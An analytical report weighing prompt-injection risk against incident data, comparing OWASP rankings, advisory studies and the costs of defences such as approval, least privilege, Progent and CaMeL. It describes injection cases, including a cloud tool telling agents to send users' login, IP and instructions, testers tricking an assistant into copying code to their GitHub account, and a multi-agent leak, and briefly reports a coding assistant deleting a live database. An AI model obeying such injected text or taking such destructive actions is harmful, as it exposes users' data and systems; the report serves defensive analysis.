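Lambros reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 between the vote and the incident data. Kappa compares how often two judges agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Suppose we sort 12 risks into high, medium and low groups of four, once by the vote and once by the data. By chance, an average of four risks would land in the same group both times. A kappa of 0.20 corresponds to between five and six.

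Lambros gives a wide 90% interval, from −0.16 to 0.57. In this example, that would run from about three matches to between eight and nine. The two rankings may therefore be unrelated or agree moderately well. Collecting more incidents probably wouldn't narrow the interval much, because the number of risks to compare would stay about the same.

Kappa also measures agreement across the whole list, so it can't show whether the vote or the data is right about injection. Two rankings could have a high kappa and still differ widely on one risk. The gap between first and 12th is large and needs a separate explanation, however closely the two rankings match on other risks.

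### Four explanations

Each of the following would produce a high place in the vote and a low one in the incident data, but they make different predictions about other evidence:

| Explanation | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| Poor fit: databases list injections under other names or not at all | Researchers who reread the records find many more injections |
| Defence effect: teams block most attacks | Attempts are common, and poorly defended systems suffer often |
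| Undetected attacks: victims don't notice or don't recognise the cause | Searches of old logs turn up injections, and known cases are mostly conspicuous ones |
| Little attacker interest: criminals have easier methods | Attempts are rare even against weak systems, and criminals attack the same systems in other ways |

All four explanations can be partly true. If databases or victims miss many injections, past damage is greater than recorded. If defences explain the gap, past damage may be small while the danger to an undefended system is large. If attackers have not been interested, the danger has been small so far even for many systems with weak defences, though it could grow quickly if their interest does.

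### Injections filed under other names

Lambros thinks much of the gap exists because prompt injection fits the CVE system poorly. A CVE is filed for a specific flaw in a specific version of a product. A model that follows an injection is following instructions, as it was built to do, but from text it shouldn't have trusted. Often there is no faulty version to name and no patch to install, and the vendor may not agree that anything is broken. Companies have also paid researchers for finding injection flaws in their agents without issuing a CVE.

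*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of this explanation. The researchers collected 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language-model software. After removing advisories about packages with only a weak connection to language models, they drew a random sample of 100. Two of them independently assigned each advisory to one or more categories from OWASP's 2025 list. They followed the same instructions and agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.76.

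| Category | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption (using up computing power or money) | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |

Injection ranked third in a sample from one of the databases that OWASP used. Because the sample is small, injection's true rank in that database could be anywhere from second to about sixth, but 12th would be very surprising.

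The difference may come partly from the number of labels allowed per advisory. Of the 18 injection advisories, ten were also labeled as improper output handling, ten as excessive agency, and seven as both, so 13 had at least one of these other labels. A classifier limited to one label per advisory might have left only five under injection. If OWASP's classifiers worked that way, they could have ranked injection much lower without missing any cases.

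Prompt injections are hard to count from the advisories. In one typical flaw, the attacker's text influences what the model writes in a request to a tool, and the software passes the request unchecked to a program that can run commands. GitHub's database classifies flaws by a standard list of programming mistakes, and the usual label for this kind is command injection, a category much older than language models. Shifat and colleagues found no field that records whether a model was involved, so anyone counting prompt injections has to read each description and work out the model's role.

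The same overlap affects the comparison between injection and excessive agency. In OWASP's September announcement, Michael Bargury, who had investigated the Cline attack, called excessive agency the risk on which the experts and the record agree most clearly. Ten of the 20 excessive-agency advisories in Shifat and colleagues' sample also involved injection. An attacker exploits such a flaw through injection and can do damage because the system has excessive agency. Part of the apparent disagreement about injection may therefore come from people giving the same event different labels.

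The study supports the experts' view that injection flaws are common in open-source software built around language models. It covers disclosed flaws, so it can't show that attackers use them. OWASP could test the explanation further by publishing a separate ranking for each database. If poor fit is the main reason for the gap, injection should rank higher in AIAAIC than in the flaw databases, because AIAAIC doesn't require a version number or a patch to record a case. Misinformation probably ranks high because of AIAAIC, since a chatbot's false answer rarely gets a CVE.

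### Whether defences explain the low count

In its report, OWASP favors this explanation, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This surely happens sometimes, as when hackerbot-claw's four injections failed.

But it has a serious problem as an explanation of OWASP's data. Three of the four databases list flaws, so blocking an attack removes nothing from them. Defensive work often adds entries, because teams that look hard for weaknesses find more and publish more fixes. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets his own code to run in another person's browser, is one of the best-known flaws in web software, and developers have had good defences against it for many years. The label still appeared 19 times among the 295 advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected. SQL injection, which has a complete remedy, appeared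 11 times.

The defence effect would be stronger in a database of harm, because a blocked attack usually harms nobody. However, sensitive information disclosure ranked about equally high in the vote and in the incident data, even though companies have protected private data for decades and spend heavily on it. For the defence effect to produce a gap of 11 places for injection and none for disclosure, teams would need to be much better at blocking injections than at preventing leaks.

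The tests from 2025 suggest otherwise, since adaptive attacks easily got past most of the published defences researchers tried. If many skilled attackers had been trying, they should have succeeded often, and at least some victims should have noticed. Defences are a more plausible explanation for products built on the most robust models of 2026, but much of OWASP's data presumably dates from before those models were released.

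If defences explain the low count of incidents, attempts should also be common. On the open web they were rare, and few had serious aims. Email could be very different, and a large provider could settle the question by publishing how many injections its filters stop and what those injections were meant to do. That count would need careful checking, because false alarms can easily outnumber real attacks when attacks are rare. If one email in a million contains an injection, a filter that wrongly flags one ordinary email in 10,000 will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one.

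Attacks on poorly defended systems should also be common. Cline's bot and Grok's wallet had weak safeguards, and attackers found both. But two cases are far too few to show that such systems are attacked regularly, particularly when so many companies give agents broad access.

Without evidence of attempted attacks, the claim that defences keep the incident count low can't be refuted. Invicti says a low count means the defences are working, but a high count would presumably have meant that attackers were getting through. If both results justify ranking injection first, the incident data can't affect its rank. The claim may still be true, but it needs evidence other than the low count it is meant to explain.

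### Attacks that nobody recognised

Lambros also points out that a successful injection may look like normal operation. Most monitoring systems look for errors, repeated attempts and malformed output. A model that follows an injected instruction typically produces none of these. Its answer is fluent and confident, so the monitoring system classes it as normal.

The known cases fit this explanation, since the attacks on Cline and Grok's wallet were both conspicuous. That suggests quieter attacks would go unrecorded, but it isn't evidence that many have happened, since the record would look the same if there had been almost none. To estimate the number, investigators would have to review the stored inputs and actions of assistants at a random sample of companies. The sample would have to include companies with no reason to suspect an attack, because searching only where someone has already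 noticed a problem would miss the quiet ones.

Undetected attacks could account for a lot of stolen information, but it is harder to believe that they account for many large financial losses. A company may never discover that somebody copied its files, but it will normally notice that its money is gone, though it might blame the wrong thing, such as a stolen password. So if injections were already causing frequent large thefts, there should be many large thefts from companies with agents in which the method remained unclear. Binance is one such case, and its investigators may yet find an ordinary explanation.

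### Attackers with easier methods

Google thinks prompt injection has hardly been worth the effort for attackers so far, and criminals who attack AI software do often use other methods. In March 2026, somebody planted a backdoor in LiteLLM, a component that connects many agent frameworks to language models. The altered version was available for three hours and had nearly 47,000 downloads, according to Help Net Security. In another case, the publisher of postmark-mcp, a tool for agents, released 15 harmless versions before adding a single line of code that stole data.

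Such cases help explain why supply-chain risks rank so high. Attackers who control a component can run their own code on every computer that installs it, without getting a model to follow their instructions. They can also test the code in advance and expect it to behave the same way each time, whereas an injection's success depends on the model, its other instructions and chance.

OWASP's round-up of exploits from early 2026 contains a similar contrast, according to a summary by Claw Times. Attackers were exploiting a flaw in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, that let them run code on the server. The round-up also included GrafanaGhost, an indirect injection that could leak data through the AI features of Grafana, a monitoring tool. The summary reports that someone found this route but doesn't mention anyone using it. Two entries are weak evidence of what criminals generally prefer,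 but the difference fits the hackerbot-claw campaign, where ordinary flaws worked and injections failed.

Attackers' lack of interest also explains where injections have appeared. Public code repositories are easy to attack automatically, and an attacker who gets into a cryptocurrency wallet can take the money at once. A stranger's mailbox is less attractive because the attacker has to guess what the assistant can reach and then find a buyer for whatever it sends back. Of the four explanations, this one has the most direct evidence about attempts, since web scans for injections found few serious ones. But the scans support it only for crude attacks in public places.

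If this is the main reason for the low count, most systems have never faced a serious attempt, so their clean records are almost no evidence of how they would cope with one. Attackers could become interested if agents gain access to more money, if other routes become harder, or if someone sells an injection that works reliably. David C's history of SQL injection is a warning, but only one precedent, and many other known weaknesses have never become popular with criminals.

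### Records that could separate the explanations

The incident data would be much more useful if it separated flaws, attempts and losses. The *Agent Incident Registry*, run by Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security, partly does this. It sorts cases into attacks in the wild, failures without an attacker, disclosed flaws and research demonstrations. It records separately whether anyone suffered real harm, so an alarming demonstration isn't counted as a loss. It also records whether a safeguard was present and what happened when the attack reached it.

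With enough cases, that last detail could help test whether defences are keeping injections out of the record. If they are, successful attacks should be concentrated in systems without safeguards. Researchers would also need to know how common safeguards are among all deployed systems. Finding that 80% of successful attacks hit systems without safeguards would be weak evidence if 80% of all systems lacked them, but strong evidence if only 20% did.

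A registry built from public reports will still miss unnoticed attacks and most failed ones. Operators have records of these in their own logs. If a group of operators reported every injection they found, blocked or successful, and how many assistants they run, researchers could calculate attempts per system for the first time.

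## How much defensive work the present evidence justifies

Companies have to set their security budgets before anyone has counted how often prompt injection is attempted. Some practitioners argue that most companies should spend little on prompt injection specifically. Others want strict limits on agents now, even though known losses are small. Both groups agree that an assistant needs protection if it reads email from strangers and can send email itself.

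### The argument for proportion

Schulhoff's *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* argues that companies needn't worry about prompt injection or jailbreaks in "99% of cases". A user who tricks a simple chatbot into a dangerous answer, he says, could get the same answer from the underlying model directly. He considers a chatbot that searches company documents safe if each user can search only what that user may see, and an agent that runs code safe if it runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment) without access to outside data. He makes an exception for assistants that read and send email, because an injected message could make them forward private mail to an attacker. He made similar points on Lenny's Podcast in December 2025.

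Schulhoff also thinks guardrails are a waste of money. A vendor runs an automated attack tool against a customer's model, finds successful attacks, as such tools always do, and sells a filter to stop them. But the filter is usually itself a language model, and the same tool can break it. He worries that the filter makes customers overconfident. He sells courses and security tests, so he competes with guardrail vendors for the same budgets.

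Schulhoff wrote that nobody had yet seen a really damaging case. Almost a year later, the clearest theft by injection is still the one from Grok's wallet, where the lasting loss was perhaps $30,000 to $40,000. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports what may be a more serious case. In March, Google's security company Mandiant responded to break-ins by a group that stole AI credentials and proprietary data. The group's techniques included injections against coding assistants and AI security scanners, but the article doesn't describe what those injections achieved.

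Schulhoff attributed the lack of damage to companies having deployed few agents, and to those agents not being very good. The podcast's host quoted the technologist Alex Komoroske, who also thought there had been no large attack because adoption was early, not because systems were secure. Companies have since deployed many more agents, and the agents are far more capable, so the lack of damage in 2025 is a poor guide to the coming years.

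The 99% is a guess, and the advice on document search is too relaxed. In EchoLeak, Microsoft's Copilot searched only files that the employee could already open, and researchers still got data out through an image address. A company therefore has to block the routes by which data can leave, as well as set permissions correctly. Schulhoff also goes too far if he means that guardrails never help. In Anthropic's September tests, extra safeguards lowered the stronger automated attacker's success rate in coding from 57% to 13%. That is a large reduction, but an attacker with a 13% chance per attempt is likely to succeed within several tries.

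Writing for RockCyber in August 2026, Rock Lambros, co-leader of OWASP's list, proposed spending the budget first on risks where the experts' vote and the incident data agree, because two independent kinds of evidence support them. He would then adjust for the company's own exposure, which he trusts more than any published ranking. Prompt injection would come after sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency.

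The delay matters less than it seems, because a company that tackles excessive agency removes permissions its agents don't need, which also limits what an injection can do. Lambros writes that limiting a model's reach is worthwhile whether injection ranks first or 12th. In practice, a company following his rule would tighten permissions before buying injection detectors. But incident data lag behind events, so a company that applied the rule mechanically would always respond late to a new kind of attack.

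Later events support his emphasis on basic security. Two months after he wrote, the attackers in the Binance theft got into the company with a fake job offer and malware. The Block reported that Binance said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, many of them similar. Binance has since promised to invest more in AI security, according to The National, but nothing it has published shows that AI-specific defences would have stopped the theft.

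Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) also finds that the most pressing problems are rarely novel attacks specific to AI. In one of Mandiant's security tests, described by Google Cloud, asking a chatbot to summarise an application's log was enough to gain unauthorised access to cloud resources. The flaw was server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make a server fetch an address the attacker chooses. It is much older than language models, and ordinary network restrictions usually stop it.

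### The argument for acting before a large loss

The security researcher Johann Rehberger thinks companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". He sees them letting models take consequential actions with less and less human oversight. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his essay at length and shares his worry. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way organisations come to accept unsafe practice. People skip a precaution, nothing happens, and skipping it becomes normal.

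One company's clean record is weak evidence of low risk. If its agents have gone a year without a successful injection, the true average could still be as high as three a year, at the usual 95% confidence limit. If 100 similar companies all had a clean year, the limit would fall to about three successful injections a year per 100 companies. Both limits hold only if every company would have noticed a successful injection.

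The best reply to Rehberger is that his argument would support the same precautions after ten quiet years as after one, and would support precautions against any other danger that hasn't materialised. The Challenger disaster was different because engineers had physical evidence of a problem in the damaged seals from earlier flights. A company can look for similar evidence by planting harmless test injections and checking its logs for actions that nobody requested. Finding nothing gives it some reason to relax, but only if it has kept such records and looked hard.

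Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) forecast in April that attacks would soon grow in scale and sophistication, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers can use agents of their own to make attacks cheaper. An attack is worth sending when its chance of success times the payoff exceeds its cost. If an injected email costs one cent to send and succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a $5 payoff brings in half a cent per email on average, which loses money. A $50 payoff would bring in five cents, making every similar mailbox worth attacking. Attacks could therefore increase suddenly, even if agents gain access gradually.

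Evidence since April supports the reasoning behind the forecast better than the forecast itself. The code on the website that tried to make agents pay for a fake licence key had long explanatory comments, which SC Media describes as typical of AI-written code. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports on an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen keys, so the keys' owners pay for the attacks. Both cases suggest that attackers' costs are falling.

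The same article describes a study by the security company Bitsight, which followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol rose 67%, while all AI-related discussion rose 45%. But criminals may mention agents because they want to use them for ordinary hacking, and Bitsight counted conversations, so its figures don't show that attacks have increased.

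Injections can also come from companies that users trust. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a case from the first week of December. A developer using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool found that some ordinary queries returned a long text telling AI agents to send back the user's login name, the computer's public IP address, their own instructions and other details. Alibaba called this a measure against automated abuse and said it would stop returning such prompts. Nobody has shown that any agent sent the data. This was hardly a criminal attack, but an agent that obeys anything from an approved supplier would have been vulnerable to it.

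Another reason to act early is that access is harder to take away than to withhold. Customers build routines around an agent that can send mail, and removing that ability disrupts those routines. Schulhoff says Perplexity repeatedly claimed to have fixed an injection flaw in its Comet browser, but the flaw came back. He thinks the company couldn't have fixed it without removing many of the browser's features.

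Waiting has advantages too. A company that bought a guardrail in 2025 may have paid for protection that adaptive attacks soon defeated, and some of the better designs sacrifice less usefulness as models improve. The argument for acting early is therefore strongest for limiting access that a company has not yet granted. The company gives up little by leaving out a permission at launch, and it can add the permission later.

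### Break-even costs for two assistants

Forcepoint's researchers, quoted by Help Net Security, say a browser assistant is low-risk if it can only summarise, but a high-impact target if it can send emails or make payments. The example below uses invented numbers to show how much this difference can affect a budget. A company has 1,000 employees, each with an assistant. In one version the assistant only summarises text, and in the other it reads the employee's mailbox and can send mail.

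| Invented input | Summariser | Mailbox agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts per assistant per year | 10 | 10 |
| Success rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average damage per success | $50 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $500 | $200,000 |

A defence that prevents 90% of the loss is worth at most $450 a year for the summarisers (45 cents each) and $180,000 a year for the mailbox agents ($180 each). The company should spend almost nothing on protecting the summarisers but could justify a serious project for the mailbox agents.

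The cost of a defence includes the work the agent can no longer do. Suppose a mailbox agent saves its user $2,000 worth of time a year, and prompt injection causes $200 a year in losses. A defence that prevents 90% of those losses but makes the agent fail at an extra 10% of its tasks saves $180 and costs $200 in lost work. Even if the software were free, the defence would lose $20 a year.

The two versions differ only in the damage per success, which accounts for the whole 400-fold difference in expected loss. For the mailbox agent alone, the most important input is the one the company knows least about. The next table changes one input at a time, over ranges that are also invented:

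| Input | Range | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per assistant per year | 0.1 to 100 | $2,000 to $2 million |
| Success rate | 0.01% to 1% | $20,000 to $2 million |
| Average damage per success | $1,000 to $100,000 | $10,000 to $1 million |

The estimate for the number of attempts has the widest range because nobody has published a count of injections in private email. Tests of current models somewhat narrow the estimate for the success rate, though a company with a weak model should assume a higher rate. Companies can use an agent's permissions to estimate the damage a successful injection could do.

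Suppose a defence costs $50 per assistant per year and prevents 90% of the loss. It pays for itself if each mailbox agent faces at least 2.8 attempts a year, or if each summariser faces about 1,100. The company can safely decide against the defence for the summariser without knowing the true number of attempts, but the decision for the mailbox agent depends on whether each one faces more than about three a year.

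These break-even points are too low for some companies. An average loss of $20,000 could come from 199 trivial cases and one that costs $4 million. At ten successful attacks a year, the large loss would occur about once every 20 years, and a small company might not survive it. The calculation also leaves out losses to other people. If a hijacked agent sends fraudulent invoices to customers, the customers may bear most of the cost, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little.

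### Training and guardrails

Training models to resist prompt injection is the cheapest defence for most companies, because the developer pays for it and customers get it with a newer model. It usually makes the model only slightly less useful. It can greatly reduce successful attacks, as in the fortyfold drop between two of Anthropic's models when they operated a computer. But training doesn't limit the damage when an attack succeeds, and it helps less when the malicious request looks like a normal part of the job.

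Guardrails are easy to add to an existing product, but they require a subscription or extra computing, and their false alarms make the product somewhat less useful. Test results vary widely. Anthropic's safeguards stopped every attack in one browser test, while adaptive attackers got past most of the published defences that researchers tested in 2025. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) reports that several cheap defences made agents more likely to obey an injection, because the added material distracted them.

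The makers of coding agents now rely heavily on automated checks. According to Willison, Anthropic made one such check, auto mode, the default in its coding tool in 2026, and Rehberger found an attack on it with a claimed success rate of 80%. A reader pointed out to Willison that an attack he had discussed in August was not strictly prompt injection, because the agent was misled by its surroundings and never followed a stranger's instructions. A guardrail that scans for instructions would have little to detect in that attack.

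### Approval and least privilege

Human approval needs no new technology, but it takes up employees' time. In the mailbox example, suppose each employee approves five emails a day for 220 working days a year, spending five seconds on each. That comes to about an hour and a half a year, or $92 at $60 an hour. Expected losses are $200 per assistant, so approval pays for itself only if it stops at least 46% of attacks. The developers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If employees did no better with emails, approval would prevent about $27 in losses, less than the $92 it costs.

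Approval works better when requests are rare and specific, so that people have a reason to read them. A company could require it only for new recipients or for messages with attachments. But even experts make mistakes. Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

Least privilege has very little downside for an agent with a narrow job. A bot that sorts bug reports needs permission to add labels, but Cline's bot could also run commands, which it didn't need to do. For coding agents, Willison endorses Rehberger's advice to run them in a sandbox, restrict their network access, monitor them, and keep passwords and keys out of their reach. These measures also work against attacks that don't fit the definition of prompt injection.

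The rules have to be precise. In a security test that Pogorelec describes, Mandiant's testers persuaded a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised exercise. They gave it an access token for a GitHub account they controlled. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so the assistant was able to copy sensitive code from internal projects to that account. A rule that named the permitted accounts would have blocked the transfer.

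Least privilege is a much greater sacrifice for a general-purpose agent, because nobody knows in advance what it will need. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper that proposes making this sacrifice by building agents that can't perform arbitrary tasks. Another option is to let a model write the rules for each task, as Progent does. Progent checks every tool call against these rules and can protect an existing agent without a rewrite.

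Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent with a small open model on part of AgentDojo. The researchers work for a company that builds similar tools. Progent lowered the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. When they disguised the injections as routine steps so that the model writing the rules would permit them, the success rate fell to 2.6%. The disguise may have made the injections less persuasive to the agent, so this was a fairly weak attack. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Few companies would use it for routine work with those drawbacks.

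### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

In 2025 Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a design that prevents untrusted text from changing an agent's plan. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks her assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

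1. A planning model reads the request but never the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. The interpreter accepts nothing from it except an email address.
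4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, which a stranger may have written.
5. Before it sends the reminder, the interpreter checks the user's rules. If she trusts the address, it sends the message. Otherwise it asks her.

An injection in the email can't add a step such as forwarding the inbox, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the email. The injection might still make the second model return the attacker's address. Willison's 2023 design also used two models but didn't track where data came from, so it would have sent the reminder to the attacker. CaMeL's record of where data came from and its rules are meant to prevent this.

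Schulhoff at first described CaMeL as a simpler system that gives an agent permission to read or send email depending on the request. He argued that it would fail if a task needed both, such as forwarding the day's operational emails to the user's chief of staff. On 10 February 2026 he added a correction saying that he had mischaracterised CaMeL and that the attack doesn't work against it. The chief of staff's address doesn't come from the emails, so an injection can't replace it with the attacker's. An injection could still influence which emails the second model classifies as operational, so the chief of staff might receive some that the user meant to keep private.

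### CaMeL's measured security and cost

Narisetty and colleagues report that in Google DeepMind's original AgentDojo test, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded. The CaMeL agent used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which makes it nearly three times as expensive to run.

CaMeL doesn't protect against injections that only distort a summary. Its developers also showed that data can leak indirectly, for example when an attacker causes an error that depends on a secret. Users have to write and maintain its security rules, and they have to decide whether to approve actions when the rules don't settle a case. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users could manage such rules, because he struggles with similar ones himself.

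In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in October on newer models, using systems in which one agent gives jobs to several others. On 112 professional tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. This fits the idea that CaMeL lowers completion rates less as models improve, though a loss of 13 points is still too much for many uses.

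They measured security on a version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases per model:

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL would greatly improve security for a company using GPT-4.1, but with GPT-5.5 it would reduce the number of completed tasks without any measured gain in security. The attacks tested were fixed, however, so a model that resists them all may still fail against others. Choi and colleagues' forged facts, for instance, often succeeded against GPT-5.2. CaMeL blocked all of them in a strict setting, but the agent then failed more than half of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise complete.

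The few attacks that still succeeded in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test exploited how agents pass work to each other. In one demonstration, the user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database that also contained an injection. A coordinating agent included the resulting text in its instructions to the agent that sends messages. The messaging agent treated everything from the coordinator as a user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. After the researchers made agents pass instructions and data through separate channels, no attack in the test succeeded. This change lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points on average.

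*INFUSE* (2026), also from October, reports much less encouraging results. The researchers adapted Progent and the main idea of CaMeL to agents that run commands, and neither clearly improved security. Progent reduced usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which they measured it. Of the defences added in that experiment, only further training the model measurably helped. They didn't implement all of CaMeL, so this doesn't refute the earlier results. But many companies would also build a simplified version and can't assume it will protect them as well as the original.

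### Defences that pay off without attackers

Some defences also limit the damage from a model's own mistakes, so they can be worth adopting even if injection proves to be a minor risk.

| Defence | Main cost | Lost usefulness | Evidence against injection | Limits ordinary errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Little, if the company would upgrade anyway | Usually small | Large gains, less certain against new attacks | Somewhat, since newer models tend to make fewer mistakes |
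| Guardrails | Subscription or extra computing | False alarms | Mixed, often poor against adaptive attacks | Only if they check actions |
| Human approval | Employees' time | Slower work | Weak if people approve by habit | Yes, if people check |
| Least privilege | Setup and upkeep | Small for narrow jobs, large for general agents | Strong in principle, mixed for automatic rules | Yes |
| CaMeL | Rebuilding the agent, about 2.8 times the tokens | 7 to 22 points in most tests, 50 in the strictest | Strong for the full design, unclear for simplified ones | Partly |

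Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database with no attacker involved, and a runaway agent produced a $50,000 cloud bill, according to Pogorelec's headline. Denying Replit's assistant permission to delete live data would have prevented the deletion, and a spending limit would have capped the bill. These restrictions would also limit what an attacker could do after taking control of either agent.

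Limits on recipients can also prevent mistakes the mailbox agent makes without any injection, which can change the calculation. Suppose each agent makes one such serious mistake every 20 years, such as sending a contract to the wrong client, and each mistake costs $2,000. Across 1,000 agents, that is $100,000 a year. If the limits prevent half of these mistakes and cost $50 per agent, they pay for themselves even if they stop no injections.

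A detector that recognises only injected instructions is useful only against injection. Rebuilding an agent around CaMeL also gives some protection from ordinary errors, because the interpreter checks each action against the rules, but the planning model can still misunderstand the request. If injection proves to be a minor risk, CaMeL would probably be worth adopting only for agents that could do exceptional damage. Meta's Rule of Two would still be useful as an easy way to decide which agents need closer attention.

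### What further research would add

How much to spend on research is a separate question, because one good result can help every company. Schulhoff thinks research into new attacks is almost entirely useless, since everyone knows that attackers can break every new model. He wants research into defences instead, although he doesn't see a promising direction.

He is right about papers that merely show another model obeying another injection, but his own work is a counterexample to the broader claim. Attack research is most valuable when it tests something that people rely on. In 2025, he and other researchers broke twelve published defences and showed that their developers' figures were unreliable. Peters-Gill and colleagues' attack was also useful, because developers could otherwise have assumed that a team of protected agents was itself protected.

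Publishing attacks can also help attackers, as when the Cline attacker copied his injection from a researcher's tests. Researchers can often explain a weakness and report the attack's success rate without releasing text that works on products still in use.

There is a clear gap in the testing of defences that restrict an agent's actions. Narisetty and colleagues point out that developers have tested these mostly against fixed attacks, the method that made earlier defences look better than they were. They propose testing with attackers who know the rules and adapt to them. Such an attacker might, for instance, try to reach his goal using only permitted actions, as Mandiant's testers did with GitHub. Testers would record the number of successful attacks, approval requests and completed tasks, and the extra computing used.

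Researchers also lack a good solution for tasks in which a stranger's text has to cause an action. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads emails and adds requested meetings to the calendar. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve each action, but the user may then approve everything by habit. It would help to know which of these tasks are safe to automate, perhaps because the user can easily undo the result.

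A count of injection attempts in private email would be more useful for setting budgets than another demonstrated attack, and the sample could be small. The company in the mailbox example needs to know whether each assistant faces more or fewer than about three attempts a year. In a month, 100 mailboxes should receive about 25 injections if the true rate is three a year, but only two or three if it is 0.3. The mailboxes would have to come from many companies, because a single campaign can reach everyone at one of them, and people would have to check the suspicious messages by hand.
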